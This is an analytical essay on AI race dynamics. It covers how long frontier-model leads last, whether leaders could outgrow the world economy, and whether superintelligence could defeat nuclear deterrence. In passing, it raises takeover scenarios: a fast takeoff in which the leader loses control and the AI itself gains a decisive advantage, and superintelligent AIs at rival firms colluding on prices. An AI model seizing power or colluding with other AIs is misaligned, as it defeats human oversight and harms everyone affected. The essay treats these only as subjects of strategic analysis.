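| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
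| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | still first in early August |

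The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 80 percent of the period from February 2024 to June 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives a later count of 12 changes.

Some of these changes were close to ties. Epoch counts any model that beats the previous top score as a new leader, even if the margin is small. Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

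OpenAI's rivals were never very far behind, even during its longest leads. If we treat scores within one point of each other as equal, its closest rival was about three months behind just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and less than seven weeks behind just before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model's score on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model was last at that level, again treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

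The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. In mid-July 2026, China's best model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was about as good as the best American model of early December, so the lag was about seven months. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell in one day to a little over four months.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model's advantage could plausibly be due to chance. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

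The longer figure fits better with the capability gap, which averaged eight points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is almost seven months of progress.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the lag on hacking skills. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind at attacking simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

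CAISI tested several kinds of ability and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. AISI and Epoch have also tested this model, so we can compare the three organizations' methods.

| How the lag was measured | How far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | at least 7 months |
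| CAISI, several kinds of ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch's index, counting scores within one point as equal | 6.5 months |
| Epoch's index, requiring an equal or higher score | 8.5 months |

The last two rows are calculated from Epoch's published scores. Changing the test or the treatment of near-ties can shift the estimated catch-up time by more than three months, so small differences between published estimates don't mean much.

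It is also unclear whether followers are catching up. AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell from 6 to 10 months, for models released between January and September 2025, to 4 to 7 months more recently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses outside data, also describes a gap that narrowed over two years, to between 4 and 8 months. But Epoch's estimate rose from an average of 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025 to 4 months in 2026.

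The same lag also puts a rival more points behind now that progress is faster. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, while non-reasoning models have improved by only 6. A four-month lag is a gap of about two points at the slower rate and almost five at the faster one.

Followers have stayed this close with far less money. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while OpenAI had about 125 times as much. Z.ai still released what was probably the most capable open-weight model of its time. Its models are also cheap to run, and DeepSeek's are even cheaper. At list prices, an attempt on AISI's simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower using DeepSeek could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude, although more attempts won't help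 with a step its model can never complete.

### What the measurements leave out

Outsiders mostly test models that companies have released. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of two models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, does not appear among the record-setting models on Epoch's index. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. The true lag is

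measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

If a follower seems four months behind based on public releases, but the leader uses its models privately for three months before release and the follower for only one, the true lag is six months. The leader's delay matters more when research is automated, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

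Followers' models may also do better on tests than on other work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Developers can also choose which results to publish. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Kimi K3 also ranked third on an independent index, but it did much worse on the governments' hacking tests. Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent ones to reduce the bias in developers' published results, but its index still has the limitations of the tests it combines.

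Gaps also disappear on tests that have become too easy. If the leader scores 99 percent and the follower 98, one may still be far more capable than the other at harder tasks. A combined index can avoid some of this, but only if people keep writing harder tests to add to it.

All these measurements also come from a period when leaders sold access to most of their best models. Followers could study those models, train on their outputs and use them to write code. If the leader stopped selling, followers would lose all of this, and we have no measurement of how fast they would catch up without it. AISI similarly warns that its own results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

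### Are leads too short to be worth racing for?

Abiri argues that leads in AI last only months. He therefore rejects what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. Giving up the rules makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead. If a rival soon has the same capabilities anyway, the country has accepted permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

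His main evidence is how quickly China has caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gaps narrowed while the US had far more computing capacity and almost 12 times as much private investment in AI.

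These figures make China look closer than it was. By the end of 2024, leading models had little room left to improve on both tests. Chatbot Arena's ratings start from an arbitrary number, so a 1.7 percent gap has no clear meaning. On Epoch's index, which includes harder tests, China was at least four months behind throughout 2025.

But four months is still a short lead, and Abiri's argument doesn't require China to have caught up. A stronger objection is that a short lead could be decisive. He accepts that racing might be rational if a year of superiority gave a country decisive benefits, and people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion think a few months could be enough. His evidence comes from years when people still did most AI research, so it can't rule this out.

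Since GPT-4, no company or country has built a lead that it could keep just because it was first. The US has stayed ahead of China, but it has had to keep improving its models to do so. This counts against a simpler argument for racing, that a country that gets ahead now will stay ahead.

### Would secrets be easier to keep after automation?

Kokotajlo expects copying to become much harder once AI does the research. In an online debate after *AI 2027* came out, he argued that very few people would then know the leader's important secrets, so rivals would have almost nobody to hire or recruit as a spy. He thinks AIs would be easier to stop from leaking than a whole industry of people, provided the leader can control its AIs. A leader with better AI could also better defend its computers against hackers.

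His opponent in the debate agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. In this view, OpenAI helped its rivals more by selling o1 and publishing information about it than any spy did. Automation would do little to prevent this, because customers could still study a product that no human designed, and rivals could still learn from its existence that such a product is possible.

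They also disagreed about how fast rivals could copy. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's progress becomes 100 times faster, people elsewhere will still need months to reverse-engineer a new product. His opponent replied that rivals would have AI too, so copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because the copier starts with more clues.

Kokotajlo accepted this for a rival with equally good AI. But a follower's AI would be worse, possibly much worse in a fast takeoff. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers. Even a follower three months behind might need a month or two to copy a product, and by then the leader would probably have replaced it with something better.

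Kokotajlo's opponent conceded that a six-month lead would be a huge advantage under these assumptions, but expected followers to get roughly equal AI once the software explosion ended. His argument therefore depends on a very steep takeoff and on the leader using its advantage before the takeoff slows. Six months is a realistic lag for China, given the measurements so far, but too long for the leading American companies, which have usually been within about three months of each other.

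Competition between those companies would also make secrets harder to keep. If two of them are almost level, each risks losing customers by keeping its best model to itself, so foreign companies can buy AI that may help them copy American technology. A company with no close rival would have more reason to refuse to sell to them, especially if it was developing new technology itself. The channels that are hardest to shut, sales of products and of access to models, may therefore begin to close only when one company is already well ahead.

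## Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world economically?

A leader might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew until all the others were tiny by comparison. Christiano objected in 2014 that AI projects are far too small for this. In a comment on Grace's guide, he adds that even the 10,000-fold jump in productivity he considers would give a billion-dollar project only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

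AI projects have grown a lot since then. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so a billion-dollar project would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. A company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $81 billion a year would have to double just over ten times.

Christiano allowed for one exception, which was that the kinds of resources that matter could change abruptly. If AI research went from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, a company with 0.01 percent of the total could suddenly have 90 percent. He thought this unlikely because the change would have to be fast and surprise most people. Otherwise, others could invest in AI research first. By 2026 much of the surprise had gone, since Anthropic alone had promised its computing partners more than $500 billion.

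### When larger economies grow faster

A small economy can also become a large one by growing faster than the others for long enough. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

The US economy is about eight times as large as the UK's, and would stay that way if both kept growing at the same exponential rate. But Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output and also improve the technology. He illustrates this with hyperbolic growth:

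Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
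| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy grows by 2 percent a year at the start and by 20 percent a year in year 45. The smaller one follows the same path 50 years later, so this is another case where the time lag stays fixed while growth accelerates. The larger economy's lead always grows here, whereas in the RAND model a lead could fade if the feedback loops were weak.

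The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size in year 50, so the formula must fail before then. But the leader can dwarf its rival without near-infinite growth. In a footnote, Davidson imagines one country with an economy 50 percent larger than another's. At 3 percent growth, the larger economy is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years equal seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

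### Why the leader would need half the world economy

Davidson then considers four objections, starting with trade. The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest formed a trading bloc and had equally good AI, the bloc would outgrow the US.

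A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away from the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks AI might give the US that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, he says, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the US about 70 percent, or China about two thirds. But his figures for Britain cover 1500 to 1900, much longer than the Industrial Revolution, and Britain's share in 1900 was still only 8 percent.

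A bloc could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output, though they would lose that majority if Australia left.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover how to build them if it stopped trading. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output doubled every year, output would recover in about 19 months, so he thinks a leader might accept the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it keep outgrowing everyone else.

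This reply assumes that everyone loses the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it and the rest of the world lost half of its own, their outputs would be equal.

### Companies that sell the country's lead

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for part of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

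Competition within the leading country makes it hard to prevent other countries from sharing in the growth. AI can supply an enormous amount of thinking, but turning that into goods takes factories, machines, raw materials and, at first, human workers. Most of these are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn far more by working with foreign manufacturers than by refusing to. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they build, are then in Germany.

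If one American AI company refused to sell to a German manufacturer, another would. Competition would also lower the price of AI, so the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. An American company with no competitors could charge much more, but the factories would still be in Germany.

Each sale benefits both companies, but it also helps the buyer's country learn how the technology works. This reduces America's share of future world output, a loss the seller has no reason to consider. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that made the country richer, and might lose customers to Chinese AI. Davidson adds that shutting out other democracies would conflict with values many Americans hold.

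He can imagine two ways it might happen anyway. A small group might seize power, use obedient AIs to run the government and economy, and block any trade that helped other countries catch up. Or the US and its allies might extend their current controls on AI chips into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian states. He thinks the second is probably more likely.

A commenter on the essay doubted that competition would give foreign manufacturers much of the profit, because superintelligent AIs working for rival companies might coordinate to keep prices high. The commenter also pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe and European powers competed with each other, yet the other continents didn't end up with most of the gains. The comparison is serious, but Europeans often used force to get favourable terms, and Davidson asks whether a leader could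 outgrow the rest of the world without it.

### Would the winners stay together?

The last of the four objections is that forming one exclusive bloc sets a precedent for forming another. If 100 people each controlled 1 percent of the world economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc for fear of being left out of a later one.

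Davidson suggests several reasons the bloc might form anyway. Its members might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises never to split again. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use to exclude the others. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

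Another commenter questioned the reply about governments, arguing that a government's power over its richest citizens comes largely from the rest of the population. If a few owners of AI held nearly all the wealth, the government might not be able to stop them from leaving everyone else behind.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

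### How fast can factories copy themselves?

All of this depends on physical production growing very fast. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could double in number about once a year if AI did all the thinking. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure with a different method. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He takes US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced its workers.

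An automated economy can grow this fast because it can reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four fifths of output, and building many more factories would be of little use without workers to run them. Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account by Binder, argues that these economists are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

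But the growth would start slowly, because the world has few robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that the economy's production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Binder also calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a six-month head start means only 1.4 times as much, and the ratio stays the same as long as both economies keep doubling at that rate. For the leader to outgrow everyone, its growth has to keep accelerating, which requires better technology. Binder deliberately leaves new technology out, though he expects it to transform production within a few doublings.

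A follower might also overtake the leader by consuming less. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start with equal output, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. At those rates, a country half the size of the leader could catch up in under two years. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows.

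### Claiming the solar system

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have more than 99.9 percent of all resources within reach.

Davidson leaves open whether the leader could take more than its share of the solar system. We might expect a leader with 60 percent of world output to be able to claim about 60 percent of the solar system, especially if other countries understood what they would lose by letting it take everything. But the first country to arrive might have a large advantage, and it might persuade the others to accept this by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

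Even if countries divided space resources in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output only because its technology is better. Once its technology reaches physical limits, the others can catch up and its share will fall. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, it can keep that share after everyone has the same technology. Space resources could therefore preserve a country's existing dominance, but they could create dominance only if there is an advantage to going first.

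### A trillion dollars, doubling every month

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he still finds it "surprisingly plausible" that one could. A company is usually better coordinated than a country. It can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, so diffusion is less of a problem.

The leading company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one through a burst of progress from automated research, and then protect it by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. For some months or years, the company would control almost all of the world's useful thinking, because AI would be doing far more of it than people.

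It would then have to acquire more than half the world's physical capital, meaning factories, buildings, machines and other equipment. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that built more machines, and do it before another company had equally good AI. In his main example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital, has nine months and doubles its capital every month. The table compares this with a slower case and a smaller one.

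| Starting capital | Time available | Doubling time | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |

Davidson first bet against monthly doubling because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. He later decided the nine months should start at the end of the software intelligence explosion. By then, the company would have much better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots, so doubling times of a few months seemed more plausible.

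He also became more doubtful about his other assumptions. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he calls a nine-month lead generous and $1 trillion too high. In the company's favor, he notes that the rest of the world would not devote all its capital to growth. He suggests that a more plausible case would be the last row with doubling times that get shorter, though he would still bet against the company.

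The outcome depends heavily on how much the doubling times shorten. With steady monthly doubling, the company ends up with only 4 percent as much capital as the rest of the world. Another commenter suggested that the growth rate might double with every three doublings of capital. In that case, the same company would pass $400 trillion in about four months, but its capital would by then be doubling every two or three days. No evidence from existing industry suggests that factories could copy themselves that quickly.

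### Could a small country do it with six months?

Kokotajlo was more confident than Davidson, his opponent in the debate about secrecy and copying, that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that even a small country could do this if it had a large enough head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be.

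In his example, Israel had a six-month lead. He first assumed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's compute and the US more than ten times as much, but he dropped this version because the US would catch up too quickly. He then assumed that the US would need another six months to develop superintelligence, which he admitted was unlikely. Israel would use the time to convert factories to make cheap, capable robots, and would pay for minerals and other materials by selling software, drugs, films and video games. When the US was converting its first factories, Israel would already have far more advanced ones.

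Davidson estimated that in a software explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. But industrial growth might continue for many years after the software explosion ended, which could give the others time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the software and industrial explosions would overlap. In his hypothetical example, Israel leads, and by the time the US had similar AI, Israel would have more than half the world economy, counting only what was useful for further growth, and could cut the US off.

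Davidson accepted that this would be enough, but doubted that we can know whether physical capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. A country that began with half a percent of world output would need its output to double every 24 days to match the rest of the world in six months, even if the others didn't grow at all. Kokotajlo's way of counting might reduce the growth required, since restaurants, for example, do little to help build robots. But Binder's estimate of several years for the first doubling makes six months look far too short without radically new technology.

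Kokotajlo was relying on such technology. He put the chance at between 5 and 50 percent that superintelligent AIs could, within three months, develop something like nanobots, which are microscopic machines that build things. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent.

They also disagreed about how much established companies could demand for their help. If only one developer had superintelligence, it would still want ASML's machines and expertise. Davidson thought ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because some of the data is on computers with no internet connection and some of the knowledge is only in people's heads. Building the machines without ASML would take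 many months, which the leader couldn't spare.

He was more impressed by the suggestion that the leader might sabotage other projects. If the leader could stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting.

Davidson also asked why Israel as a whole would benefit, since an AI company there would have many more potential partners abroad than at home. Unless the state and the company effectively merged, he argued, the company might outgrow the world and leave most of Israel behind. Kokotajlo had assumed that the two would work closely together, though he thought the company might outgrow the world without the state. He expected the rest of the world to catch up eventually unless the leader used its economic size to conquer territory or expand into space.

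## How large a lead would military dominance require?

A leader that can't outgrow its rivals might still defeat them in a war. The lead it would need depends mostly on whether they have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways, but their nuclear weapons would still limit what it could force them to do. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those weapons too. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because complete world domination includes dominating the other nuclear powers.

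### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be enough even against a nuclear power. His argument has four steps:

1. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. They invent better sensors, stealthier drones, stronger missile defences and superhuman hacking tools, and perhaps kinds of weapons that nobody has imagined yet.
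3. Robot factories produce these weapons in huge numbers, such as millions of interceptors and billions of drones.
4. The leader finds and destroys its rival's nuclear forces, and shoots down whatever the rival still manages to launch.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, which he uses to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, with at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition. The coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

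This roughly fits his estimate of the speed-up. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of progress at the normal pace, but a lead of six months equals only five.

For shorter leads he relies on a different argument. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he says, AI could go from roughly human-level to far better than people in a few months. The first superintelligences might then be enough for military dominance, even before the leader had deployed them widely. They might shut down a rival's military by hacking it, threaten the rival's leaders with small swarms of drones or design new biological weapons. He calls this only plausible. It mostly skips the third step, so the leader would depend on a few new weapons working extremely well the first time.

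The Gulf War is a weak guide to such a case. The coalition's lead was in weapons it had already built and troops it had already trained, and it spent months moving them to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed to drive it out of Kuwait rather than to rule it.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, divide AI progress into numbered levels. They think people who favour racing assume that reaching some level gives a developer a decisive advantage over rivals just one level below. But the leader might have to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. If the closest rival were four months behind, the leader would have to climb a level about every eight days to be 15 levels ahead.

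In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that the races to develop electricity, cars and computers barely changed the balance of power. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. When the US invented stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none.

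Alexander makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI passes some threshold and then improves itself almost without limit. A country six months behind could then find that its rival had gained fusion power and nanotechnology overnight. He is sceptical of this because compute often limits progress.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also draw on Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn better AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to speed up their manufacture soon. Binder's estimate that an automated economy would take several years to double its production also suggests that building the weapons could take much longer than designing them.

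A rapid intelligence explosion might open a large gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no person or government would have the advantage. Alexander agrees that developers would have no time to correct an AI at one level before it reached the next. A takeoff fast enough that a few months' lead could be decisive would therefore also leave the leader the least time to make sure its AI obeyed it. The AI itself might still gain a decisive advantage, which would count under Bostrom's definition.

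### What defeating deterrence would take

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about three ways an attacker could take this capability away. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences that stop the retaliation.

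Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, or direct fleets of underwater drones. But the attacker would need an enormous number of drones, some in waters its rival patrols, and the rival could jam their signals or mislead them by playing recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

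Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move from one hiding place to another. AI looks better suited to finding these, because the US probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. The defender could hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country far behind in AI could still protect its missiles.

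Missile defence has to identify and destroy incoming warheads within about 30 minutes, and decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles that Iran fired. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through, and a country the size of the United States is much harder to protect. According to Winter-Levy, the US is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

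The remaining option is to attack the command systems. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help most by hacking, though he is very uncertain how much this would achieve. It might only delay retaliation while the attacker looked for the remaining weapons.

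Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes automated retaliation as a way to deter an enemy that might be able to destroy the command system first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated retaliation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite recent assurances from several governments. A follower could therefore counter a superintelligence with a much cruder machine, but doing so would increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

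In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the follower still has to prepare a defence, but a follower with nuclear weapons already has one when the race begins. The leader has to find a way around it, and the follower can keep improving it in the meantime.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks and missile silos at almost the same time. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. The table shows how hard it is to destroy every target, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

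| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 targets | Chance of destroying all of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

In reality, the chances would not be independent. A method that found one submarine would probably find others like it, and a decoy that fooled the attacker once might fool it every time. Complete success and large-scale failure are therefore both more likely than the table shows.

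The attacker also couldn't find out in advance which to expect. Lalwani and Winter-Levy note that no country can practise on its rival's real submarines, and that testing malware on a rival's nuclear command system might look like the start of a war. The attacker could run simulations, but these would only be as accurate as its knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To be certain, the president would also have to know that the AI had identified every decoy.

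How certain he would need to be depends on what he thinks he could win and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

A strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the damage from retaliation, multiplied by the chance of failure, plus the cost of the attack itself. If that cost is small enough to ignore, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the value of the prize is at least a ninth of the damage from retaliation. A government that thought retaliation would be 1,000 times as bad as victory would be good would need about a 99.9 percent chance of success.

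The paper argues that an AI race is different because the loser can't threaten a second strike. It assumes that the first country with AGI would dominate every other in all domains, which is the point in question. A follower would still have submarines at sea when the leader finished its AI, so it might still be able to threaten a second strike.

Some strategists don't think a first strike has to prevent all retaliation. Winter-Levy describes a long-running debate between most academics, who think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage, and supporters of "damage limitation", who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The US government has long followed the damage limitation approach. An AI that made a strike much more effective could therefore make American threats more credible even if the other side could still retaliate.

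Rodriguez writes in her summary of the interview that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. If the rival had 300 warheads, 15 would survive. Missile defences that stopped 90 percent of those would let one or two through on average, with an almost 80 percent chance that at least one reached its target. A government intent on avoiding all damage would still be deterred, but one that believed in damage limitation might not be.

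### Could AI make an attack affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a first strike impossible. It suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines across the oceans, as well as tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A follower without equally good AI would still pay the old prices for its weapons.

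In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country can therefore overwhelm its rival's defences for a tenth of what the defences cost. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead. The tenfold cut he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A much richer leader might win at equal prices, though the follower could still add cheap decoys.

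Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research, about 21 percent on sales and administration, and most of the rest on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by 50 to 70 percent. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to make production about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale thinks some of this reduction is possible because many components cost far more than the materials in them. A device that helps satellites orient themselves can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

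His plan would also take years, and rivals could see much of it. Winter-Levy says that other countries would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors or built huge missile defences, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if the leader suddenly became better at analysing images and signals it already had. A short lead is therefore more dangerous if existing data are enough than if the leader has to build something first.

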